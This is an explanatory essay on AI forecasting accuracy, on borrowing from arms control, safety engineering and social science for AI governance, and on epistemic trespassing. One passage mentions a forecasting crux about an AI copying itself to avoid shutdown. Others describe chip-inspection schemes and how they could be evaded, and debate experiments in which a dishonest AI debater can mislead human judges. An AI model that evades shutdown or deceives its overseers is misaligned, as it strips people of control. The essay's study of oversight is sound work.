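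The format may have contributed. In an account quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took AI risk more seriously than most, wrote that the organisers had spread the debate too thinly over 59 questions instead of focusing on a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass human abilities. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was the same hype that had led to disappointment before, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

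The institute tested whether more time on a single subject would help. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. Over eight weeks the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Their task was to find "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds most.

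The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Persuasion explained little of the worried group's small drop. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

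The Forecasting Research Institute found that each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably did not explain their disagreement. One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between the two sides from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

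Although their headline figures differed, the two groups made similar forecasts on other questions. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a severe outcome, such as extinction or a collapse in human well-being, at 30% over the next thousand years, and the worried group put it at 40%. They differed over speed. The worried group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

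The two groups reached their dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the fact that more intelligent species, including humans, have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Neither starting point is technical knowledge about AI, so a sceptic could learn a great deal about machine learning without giving up theirs.

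### The first results

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports nearly identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

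The AI questions were different. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what actually happened. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY are tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
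| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The Brier score is a common way to grade a forecast. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible scores 1. If we treat the Olympiad forecast as a yes-or-no question, the experts score (1 − 0.086)², or about 0.84, and the superforecasters score (1 − 0.023)², or about 0.95. Someone who knew nothing and answered 50% would have scored 0.25.

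Both groups did badly, but the experts did better. Their lead looks smaller in Brier scores than it might to someone betting money. A bookmaker who set fair odds from the superforecasters' forecast would have had to pay about $43 on a $1 bet, compared with about $12 at the experts' odds.

Four outcomes are a small sample, and they are less independent than they seem because better language models raised all of them. It may be fairer to count them as one large development that surprised the experts less.

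The experts' lead on AI may also have arisen because specialists tend to be enthusiastic about technology in their own field, and in AI that enthusiasm happened to be justified. Experts expected faster change than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

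Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than the difference between experts and superforecasters, but even the median did not beat the rule that extended the trend.

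The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, so the organisers could not use accuracy to judge whose views on long-run risk to trust, as they had also hoped to do. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is therefore little reason to prefer their 3% estimate of the chance of extinction to the superforecasters' 0.38%.

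Reciprocal scoring, another possible shortcut, gave the opposite result. People who were better at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of risk. But Hadshar warns that the superforecasters' advantage here came from predicting one another's answers. They are a small community who have discussed forecasts together a lot, and they were no better than the experts at predicting the experts' answers.

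### The record since 2025

The tournament's forecasts were final in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. One of superforecasters' main strengths is that they normally keep revising their forecasts as news comes in, but they could not revise these after that date.

This excuse applies less to more recent forecasts. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

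Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. They know what their laboratories are about to release, so their record may reflect inside information more than technical depth. They also have a commercial reason to be optimistic, but it distorted their forecasts less than one might expect.

Specialists made some of the worst mistakes too. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Their median answer was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Most of the researchers knew how to build AI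 systems but did not foresee how soon those systems would transform mathematics. AI experts can also misjudge how soon AI will transform other professions, as Geoffrey Hinton did with radiologists.

Superforecasters have since revised their views more than AI experts have. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys both groups and the public in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from April and May 2026 with those from the summer of 2025. Respondents rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06, the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25.

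On some questions, superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do. For example, the median superforecaster expects AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028 on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median expert expects this by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The survey's rough definition of artificial general intelligence is AI that beats top professionals at almost all non-physical work. Superforecasters and experts both think it 80% likely that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such AI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

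Even so, AI was already catching up with the new forecasts. All three groups' median forecasts for the longest task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026 were between three and four hours. A model had reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

Superforecasters may therefore be slower to see a break in a trend but quick to adjust once it is obvious. If so, an organisation that needs early warning would do better to listen to specialists, while one that can ask again every few months loses less by relying on superforecasters. But superforecasters may be less willing to revise their estimates of extinction risk. When the institute went back to a few of the tournament's forecasters in May 2023, after GPT-4 came out, most did not want to change their answers.

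### Why base rates fail when a trend breaks

Superforecasters rely heavily on base rates (how often similar things have happened before), which works well when there is a long record. Astral Codex Ten notes that the tournament's two groups gave similar and reasonable answers about natural pandemics, for which there are centuries of data, and disagreed mainly about things that had never happened.

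A changing trend is hard to extrapolate because the record contains two different periods. Suppose scores on a test rise by 5 points a year for four years and by 15 in the fifth. The average rise is 7 points, so a forecaster who relies on the whole record predicts 7 for next year. That is sensible if the jump was a fluke. If it came from a new training method that still has room to improve, 15 is a better guess, and forecasts based on the average will be too low every year until the old data no longer matter much. To choose between the two predictions, the forecaster has to know why the scores jumped, which the scores alone cannot show.

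Todd says he faced this choice in early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last. He often guessed halfway between the two trends, which would be 10 points in the made-up example. The faster trend continued, so his forecasts were too low. He had correctly identified what was driving progress, including training by trial and error and giving models more time to think. This helped him predict the direction of the change, but he still underestimated its size.

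He also misread the scale. On a test where progress multiplies the score at a steady rate, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. After the first rise, someone who counts percentage points will expect the score to reach 6% over the next equal period, when it will reach 8%.

Forecasters must also decide which past cases count as similar. McCluskey's fellow superforecasters compared recent progress with 75 years of AI hype, and with technologies such as the internet that had affected economic growth less than their admirers predicted. The worried participants in the follow-up project compared AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Both comparisons are base rates of a kind, and much of the disagreement comes from which one people choose. Forecasters with broad knowledge have more comparisons to choose from, but they need some knowledge of AI to judge which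 one fits.

### Who counts as an expert?

The experts' higher estimates of risk may partly reflect who becomes an expert on AI risk. These specialists have thought about the danger more than most people, but someone who thinks that AI might kill everyone has a strong reason to study the subject, while someone who finds the idea silly will usually study something else.

Readers commenting on the institute's announcement pointed out two signs that the tournament's experts may not have been representative. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom consider AI a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. And 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. In the follow-up project, the organisers deliberately selected the worried group, recruiting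 through staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the wider effective altruism community.

Some of the experts may also have known little about the technology. McCluskey did not notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. If the rest were similar, the tournament mostly compared superforecasters with people who study AI's dangers, and its results may understate how well machine-learning specialists would have forecast the benchmarks.

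Superforecasters are a selected group too. They earned the title mainly by predicting political and economic events over the next year or two, where the usual answer is that nothing dramatic happens. Such questions probably favour people who expect continuity, and they may expect it in AI as well, where that assumption could be less reliable.

In the summer of 2022, users of Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast, put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30%, while the tournament's superforecasters put it at 9%. Astral Codex Ten suggests that Metaculus attracts people who already worry about such catastrophes. A forecaster's social circle may therefore affect their forecast as much as the breadth or depth of their knowledge does.

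### Generalists who are not superforecasters

Most generalists who work on AI policy have never had their forecasts scored. The superforecasters' record does not show that these generalists forecast well, because the Good Judgment Project chose superforecasters for accuracy, not breadth of knowledge. A superforecaster may even work as a specialist in another field.

The tournament included no group of ordinary generalists. The closest group was a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile. This suggests that education and general knowledge are not enough to forecast well. A policy adviser who reads about AI every day would probably score somewhere between the public and the superforecasters, but nobody has measured where.

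Todd, a writer on AI and careers rather than a machine-learning researcher, predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete six-hour tasks with 80% success. Most forecasters said three hours, and his figure seems on track. But he also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a problem as hard as a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. His record is mixed and he scored it himself, so this one case can't show whether generalists or specialists forecast AI better.

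Forecasting skill may be easier to acquire than its reputation suggests. Leech and Yagudin had 33% confidence that subject expertise, basic training and regular forecasting practice are enough to match the best forecasters. If so, a machine-learning researcher could become a good forecaster faster than a good forecaster could learn machine learning. Warren Hatch of Good Judgment objected to their framing and argued for using experts and superforecasters together whenever possible.

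The tournament results support Hatch at least on the value of pooling forecasts, since the median forecast was much better than a typical individual's. A generalist who has to advise on the pace of AI can pool forecasts on a small scale by collecting estimates from several specialists and a few practised forecasters and taking the median. The generalist can then ask someone who knows the technology to explain any large departure from the recent trend.

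## What has knowledge from other fields contributed to AI safety and governance?

AI safety and governance have borrowed several useful methods from other fields, including inspection schemes from nuclear arms control, safety cases from high-risk industries, and experiments on how well people judge arguments. Few of the people who introduced these methods had mastered both fields. Most knew one field well, learned enough of the other to see how the methods had to change, and asked specialists to correct their mistakes. Nobody knows how often such borrowing works, because people rarely record failed attempts.

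### What could inspectors count?

Nuclear inspectors spend much of their time checking states' accounts of their nuclear material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare how much material they have and where it is. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and install cameras. If some of the material is missing, the state may be diverting it to a bomb.

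In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) asked whether AI treaties could be verified in a similar way to nuclear ones. He learned how nuclear inspections work mainly from a textbook and the treaties themselves. His outside reviewers included John Carlson, who has written about nuclear safeguards since the 1990s. For the computing side, he relied on a proposal that Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, was writing at the same time.

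Inspectors need to count something that is hard to hide and has few other uses, or they will have to pry into a lot of unrelated business. Two years later, Baker and colleagues compared the main candidates for what to count.

| Resource | Specific to large-scale AI? | Physical footprint |
|---|---|---|
| High-end AI chips | Relatively | Relatively large |
| Training data | Somewhat | Small |
| Algorithms | Relatively | Small |
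| Researchers and engineers | Somewhat | Medium |
| Electricity | Somewhat, in some cases | Relatively large |
| Cooling water | No | Varies |

Only a few companies can make chips, so in this respect chips should be easier to track than uranium. Baker points out that uranium sources and nuclear facilities are much less concentrated.

In Baker's sketch of how the accounts could work, inspectors would track the machines that make chips, watch factory gates for unreported shipments, check data centres for chips with randomly chosen serial numbers, and be present when owners destroy old chips. Most of these steps have close precedents in nuclear arms control.

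The IAEA's early nuclear inspections concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq nearly built a bomb by working in buildings next to them. States gave inspectors much stronger powers to look for undeclared sites only after the 1991 Gulf War exposed the programme. Baker therefore suggests starting with a limited system for AI that governments can easily strengthen later, an idea that might not occur to a chip engineer, even one who could design an excellent activity log.

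### How to catch a forbidden training run

Knowing where the chips are does not reveal what they are doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to find out. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.)

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. In Shavit's scheme, each chip saves a copy of the weights in its memory at random times, along with a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the weights change. The developer also keeps a record of the data and settings used in each run. When an inspector picks a chip, the developer has to produce the record that explains its hashes, and the two sides check that the recorded training would have led to those weights. Shavit thought it plausible that nobody could fake such a record, but left this as an open problem.

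Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. Suppose a country has 100,000 chips and uses 314 of them for a year on a run that breaks the rules. If chips save their weights every ten days on average, about 95% of those 314 will have saved some in any given month. A randomly chosen chip therefore has about a 0.3% chance (0.00314 × 0.95) of holding evidence, and the chance that *n* inspections all miss the evidence is about 0.997ⁿ. With 771 inspections over the year, the chance of finding none is about 10%.

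Shavit also estimated the staff needed to inspect chips worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100, catching a training run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. The number of inspections is roughly proportional to the world's computing power divided by the size of the run. The world now has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would require about twice the staff if they were all this fast. Looking only for runs ten times as large would cut the staff needed to a tenth.

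Nuclear inspections also offer a precedent for protecting secrets. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, the host country opened the front of a missile but put a soft cover over the contents, so inspectors could count the warheads without learning their design. With Shavit's method, an inspector can similarly match a hash of the weights to a record without seeing the weights.

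### Where chips stop resembling uranium

Keeping accounts of material can reveal that uranium is missing, but not that someone has copied a model, because copying leaves the original in place. Shavit acknowledges that once an illegal training run has produced a model, people could copy it undetectably and use it on consumer hardware. Inspecting chips can help stop people from creating a dangerous model, but it does much less to stop the model from spreading.

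Algorithms also improve, so the computing power needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas the IAEA has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. If a better algorithm halves the computing power needed, the treaty has to halve its limit on training runs, and Shavit's formula then requires twice as many inspections. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers checking the algorithms as well, by reviewing the code on monitored computers for new methods. Reviewing code goes well beyond counting, and nuclear inspection offers no equivalent to copy.

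Another difference is that AI chips have civilian uses almost everywhere. The same chips can model the climate, and Shavit found no straightforward way to tell such work from training, so some chips would have to be exempt at first. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), software can now recognise AI training in cloud data centres whose users cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who disguise their work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off any chips that inspectors could not adequately check. This would do serious harm if the chips were running a hospital's software.

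Nuclear inspectors can also measure what they are looking for. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles, which had identical first stages. A 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20, and inspectors told the two apart by the neutrons they gave off. Inspectors have no comparable way to tell from a model's weights what it will do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that methods for reading a model's internal workings cannot yet produce evidence that all AI experts would accept. An inspector could therefore confirm that a developer trained a model as declared and still not know whether the model was safe.

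### From a comparison to working designs

Researchers have since turned Baker's and Shavit's ideas into more detailed plans. Baker and colleagues began with the IAEA's framework and modified it until it covered every way of breaking a rule on large-scale AI. The result was six largely independent layers of checks, three that use technology and three that rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spies. Baker and colleagues judge that the human layers could be ready soonest, and that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until there is much more research.

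*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) borrows from START, a US–Soviet arms treaty under which inspectors continuously watched the perimeter and gates of certain sites. Inspectors could do the same at data centres within two years, mostly with the fences and cameras the centres already have. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips in a form both countries could trust, though it would not find hidden chips.

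Some of the most useful knowledge from other fields concerns how institutions work. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, proposed an AI inspectorate modelled on the body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons. The chemical weapons treaty lets any member demand an inspection of another, but members tend not to do so when the suspect has a powerful ally. Under the proposal, unusual computing activity would therefore trigger an inspection automatically. Someone who knew only the text of the treaty might have copied the right to demand inspections without realising that alliances can deter states from using it.

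How close AI verification is to working is a matter of judgment. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that, with serious effort, countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years. Baker's 2023 conclusion was more conditional. He thought that, after substantial preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear negotiators had overcome, but he was assessing how hard verification would be, not whether governments want it. Applying arms-control knowledge to AI has so far produced designs and policy advice, but no treaty between the leading AI powers that would test them.

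### When a comparison misleads

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, researcher Matthijs Maas reviewed how such comparisons affect policy. He sorted 55 analogies for AI into five groups (Making Science Public, 2025). The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* summarises his argument and includes "critical strategic asset" and "generally enabling technology" among its examples. Maas thinks neither is strictly right or wrong, but that the choice between them could shape policy. An official who sees AI as a strategic asset may favour secrecy and export controls, while one who compares it to electricity may favour common standards and wide access.

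The Manhattan Project is a popular comparison for AI in Washington, but copying its urgency doesn't teach officials how to handle the release of a model. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* notes that a congressional commission recommended a similar programme for advanced AI in 2024, and that the US energy secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in 2025. The original project was a secret government effort to build the first atomic bombs, which the government would keep, whereas AI companies release their models to the public, and much of the danger comes from what users then do with them.

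Even a comparison limited to nuclear verification can be too loose. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) and his fellow nuclear specialist James McKeon complain that people in AI often mix up two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. Arms-control treaties such as START let rivals check that each is keeping to limits on weapons they both have. A US–China agreement on training runs would have more in common with START, so a call for "an IAEA for AI" leaves open how the two countries would inspect each other. Baker avoided this confusion by examining non-proliferation, limits on weapons and test bans separately.

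Comparing AI to another field is more useful if the comparison specifies what the two must have in common for a borrowed method to work, which "AI is like nuclear weapons" does not. For example, keeping an inventory works only for objects that are scarce and hard to copy, so it might work for chips but not for models.

Panda and McKeon also say that the main obstacles to nuclear verification were political rather than technical, and want more contact between the two communities. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy's interview with 80,000 Hours touches on the opposite gap, that nuclear specialists do not always keep up with advances in AI. A few people have worked in both fields. Chris McGuire, a guest on ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, was the US State Department's lead expert on US–Russian nuclear arms control before he worked on chips.

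### Hazard analysis and safety cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power have spent decades studying how complex systems fail. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had audited facial-recognition systems, and Roel Dobbe, who trained as a control engineer, argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2020) that AI researchers had taken too narrow a view of accidents. An influential 2016 paper had used an imaginary cleaning robot to illustrate them. Raji and Dobbe looked at real incidents and concluded that nobody could fully explain them without considering the people and organisations around the machine.

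In 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. US investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash, but its software never identified her as a pedestrian, partly because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at a phone, and Uber had supervised its drivers poorly. Either better software or better supervision might have saved her.

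Hazard analysis is a way to look for such combinations before anyone gets hurt. In the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson's version, analysts map who or what controls each part of a system, from the managers down to the brakes. For each controller, they ask what would happen if it did the wrong thing, acted too late or did nothing. For *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* (2023), Shalaleh Rismani and colleagues discussed this method and an older one with 30 people in the AI industry. They concluded that both could add some structure to companies' assessments of social and ethical risks, but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry.

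One contribution from other fields is the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators require one for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. An engineer writing one for a nuclear plant can use the known failure rates of pumps and valves, but a language model has no parts with known failure rates and no fixed list of uses.

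Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute and elsewhere have therefore looked for other kinds of argument. In a 2024 safety case template for cyberattack risks, the developer lists the ways a model could help an attacker, chooses a test for each, and shows that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm. Once a model does well on the tests, this argument fails and the developer has to show that its safeguards work. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework commits the company to reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities.

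AI developers would also benefit from studying how safety cases have failed. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Leveson has warned that anyone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is. This tendency is probably stronger in an AI company with a product to launch, and a researcher who has read only the safety case template may not know to guard against it.

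### Testing the human judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist, and Amanda Askell, a philosopher, both then at OpenAI, pointed to a gap between machine learning and social science. Machine-learning researchers were designing ways for people to supervise AI systems that knew more than their supervisors, but had little idea how well people would do it. In one design, called debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Debate works only if the truth is usually more persuasive than a lie, and researchers have to test people to find out whether it is. AI systems could not yet debate well in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell suggested having people debate instead.

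OpenAI tested debate on physics problems. By 2020 its researchers had found that a dishonest debater could build an argument so long and tangled that the honest debater could not find the mistake.

A New York University group led by Samuel Bowman, who trained as a linguist, ran other experiments. Judges answered questions about a long story they had not read, with help from people who had. In 2022 the group reported that short debates did not help. In 2023, with longer exchanges and more practised debaters, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned one adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

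These results are encouraging, but the task was fairly easy for debate because the judges chose between only two answers and the debaters could prove a point by quoting the story. An argument about whether a new AI system is safe may have no text to settle it.

In 2025, Irving and two colleagues proposed a form of debate meant to prevent tangled arguments. By then he was at the UK AI Security Institute, where he also helped write a sketch of a safety case that relies on debate. The sketch combines ideas from safety engineering and the study of human judges.

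Few of the people who ran these experiments were psychologists. The field adopted psychology's methods more than it hired people trained in them. Some people in AI governance argue that few jobs specifically require social scientists, because most employers want general research skills that people can learn in many ways. They may be right about the jobs, but some research questions need particular training. For example, an economist would probably learn much faster than a newcomer how the supply of research talent affects a technology company's progress.

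### The transfers nobody remembers

Arms control, safety engineering and experiments on judges are well-known examples because they led to useful work. Three successes would be much less impressive out of 300 attempts than out of five, and nobody has counted the attempts. People seldom write up comparisons that turned out to be useless, though the New York University group did report that short debates did not help.

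The arms-control evidence also comes from selected cases. Baker studied nuclear weapons because that is where states have made most of their ambitious attempts at verification. A study from the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) compares 31 arms control agreements to see whether states design stronger checks for more dangerous weapons. Because it covers only agreements, it leaves out deals that negotiators abandoned over inspections. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and US drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections to enforce the ban on biological weapons because they feared for their trade secrets.

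Biological weapons may be a closer parallel to AI than nuclear weapons are, since private companies hold the valuable secrets and the equipment has many civilian uses. Someone who had started with biological weapons would probably have been less optimistic than Baker. Baker points out that even the best nuclear verification systems have had few known attempts at cheating to detect. The public also would not know about violations that stayed secret.

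These transfers are also hard to credit to generalists. Baker comes closest to being one, and Richard Ngo has praised his study as a model of applying one outside topic to AI. But Baker needed Shavit's technical design, and Shavit, whose main contribution was to computing, cited Baker for the lessons of arms control. Irving and Askell specialized in different subjects, and neither was a social scientist. They needed enough breadth to see that the missing knowledge was about people, but they didn't have to supply that knowledge themselves.

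Breadth seems to have mattered most at the beginning, when someone had to notice that another field had already faced a similar problem. Working out the details then took more depth than one person was likely to have. Baker wrote his 2023 study alone, with a textbook and a few reviewers. The 2025 study involved five authors and 18 outside experts. One of those experts estimated that the United States has only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, including graduate students.

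## When do people go wrong outside their own field?

People tend to go wrong outside their own field when they answer a question confidently without knowing which facts or skills they lack. Specialists do this as well as generalists, and success in their own field can make the gaps harder to see. Many AI policy questions span several fields, so nobody can avoid the risk entirely.

### What a trespasser lacks

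The chemist Linus Pauling won Nobel prizes for his work in chemistry and his campaign against nuclear weapons. He later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers tested this and found no such effects, he accused them of fraud and careless science.

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne uses Pauling as an example of an expert in one field who passes judgment in another, where he lacks expertise. For Ballantyne, expertise requires enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions reliably and enough skill to weigh that evidence. A trespasser lacks one or both. A machine-learning researcher who writes about arms control may never have read the treaties, or may have read them without understanding how states interpret them. Ballantyne objects only to confident opinions, and thinks it is often fine to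 investigate another field's questions.

Suppose an expert holds a view, then learns that another field has relevant evidence she has never seen. This shows that she reached her view in an unreliable way, though the view may still be true. Ballantyne concludes that she should be less sure of it unless she can explain why the missing evidence doesn't matter. A mechanic, for example, can skip a slow engine test if he knows that a quick one is reliable. An expert who trespasses on another field can't justify skipping its evidence this way, because she knows that her own field isn't enough to answer the question.

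Trespassers often fail to notice what they don't know. Ballantyne cites the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning, who argued that people need much the same knowledge to recognise a right answer as to produce one. Other researchers have since disputed how much of the effect they found is a statistical artefact. Success also attracts invitations to speak on other subjects, and sometimes money, as when vitamin manufacturers paid for Pauling's campaign. A generalist with no great reputation in any field gets fewer such invitations, but works across more fields and so has more chances to make mistakes.

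*What's wrong with epistemic trespassing? (2021)* argues instead that trespassing is wrong because experts abuse their authority over people who cannot check what they say. On this view, Pauling's Nobel prizes made his conduct worse, since an unknown chemist with the same opinions would have misled fewer people.

### When a trespasser has a defence

A trespasser can sometimes justify ignoring another field's expertise by arguing that it has nothing relevant to offer. For example, nobody has to learn to cast a horoscope before rejecting astrology. But people dismiss fields too easily. Ballantyne says many philosophers have told him that a famous problem in his specialty is a waste of time.

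A trespasser could also argue in their defence that their own evidence settles the matter. They would then have to explain why well-informed people are still arguing about it.

Ballantyne expects trespassers to argue most often that their skills transfer, so that someone who reasons well about physics or software should also reason well about other things. Psychologists have found that skills do sometimes transfer. In a 1941 experiment, boys shot at an underwater target, which appeared slightly out of place because water bends light. When the experimenters changed the depth, boys who had learned about refraction adjusted faster than those who had not. Their knowledge still applied because the new task had the same structure as the old one.

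However, people often fail to notice that two problems share a structure. In a 1980 study, participants who had solved a puzzle about one subject failed to solve a puzzle about another, even though the same idea solved both. People may also see a similarity that isn't there. When researchers told schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. One child added the animals to get 36 and explained that you add in problems like this.

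Distance between fields also matters, since training in a neighbouring field helps but doesn't replace training in the field itself. The psychologist Samuel Wineburg asked historians and high-school students to explain a battle of the American Revolution from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects did better than the students.

Ballantyne concludes that people should trust their skills to transfer to a new field only if they have a record of good judgment there or good reason to think that its problems share a structure with those in their own field. Counting AI chips is similar enough to the way nuclear inspectors count uranium to meet the second condition fairly well. Even then, a person with the right skills needs the new field's evidence.

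Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that trespassers can use this defence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a trespasser must also know whom to defer to and how cautiously to disagree. This knowledge is largely tacit, so a newcomer might read a hundred papers without learning that specialists stopped trusting one of the laboratories years ago.

### When every answer trespasses somewhere

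The main difficulty for Ballantyne's argument is that many questions need evidence or skills from several fields. He calls these "hybridized questions" and gives the example of what killed the dinosaurs, which involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Another such question is whether the United States and China could verify an AI treaty. Almost anyone who answers a hybridized question confidently trespasses on a field outside their own. Ballantyne does this too, as a philosopher whose argument relies on psychology experiments.

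He accepts that people must trespass to answer most important questions, and suggests ways to do it more safely. They can learn the other field, as the philosopher Al Mele did when neuroscientists claimed to have shown that free will is an illusion. They can also make their answer conditional. An engineer might say that a device will detect a forbidden training run if inspectors can enter the building, and leave it to diplomats to say whether inspectors can. Conditional answers work less well when the parts of a question affect one another, as when better monitoring makes a treaty harder to negotiate.

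Ballantyne also suggests working with someone from the second field who can test the answer. Baker did this when he asked a nuclear safeguards specialist to review his study of AI treaties. But an outsider may not know whether the specialist holds unusual views.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* extends this point to laypeople choosing between experts. Suppose two experts disagree, and a layperson trusts one because the other seems to have a financial interest in the outcome. The layperson may not know enough to judge how much that interest matters, so the choice is itself close to trespassing. This is a serious problem for generalists who advise governments, because choosing between experts is much of their job. They have to choose, but they can tell officials how unsure they are.

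It is also unclear who should decide where one field ends and another begins. The economics writer Noah Smith points out in his Noahpinion blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that experts in a community largely certify one another. A group can therefore control a subject without having the knowledge it claims, which he calls "epistemic squatting". He also complains that Ballantyne neglects the benefits of outsiders, who face less pressure to agree with the group. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, the writer Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks against the advice of leading health agencies, which later changed their position.

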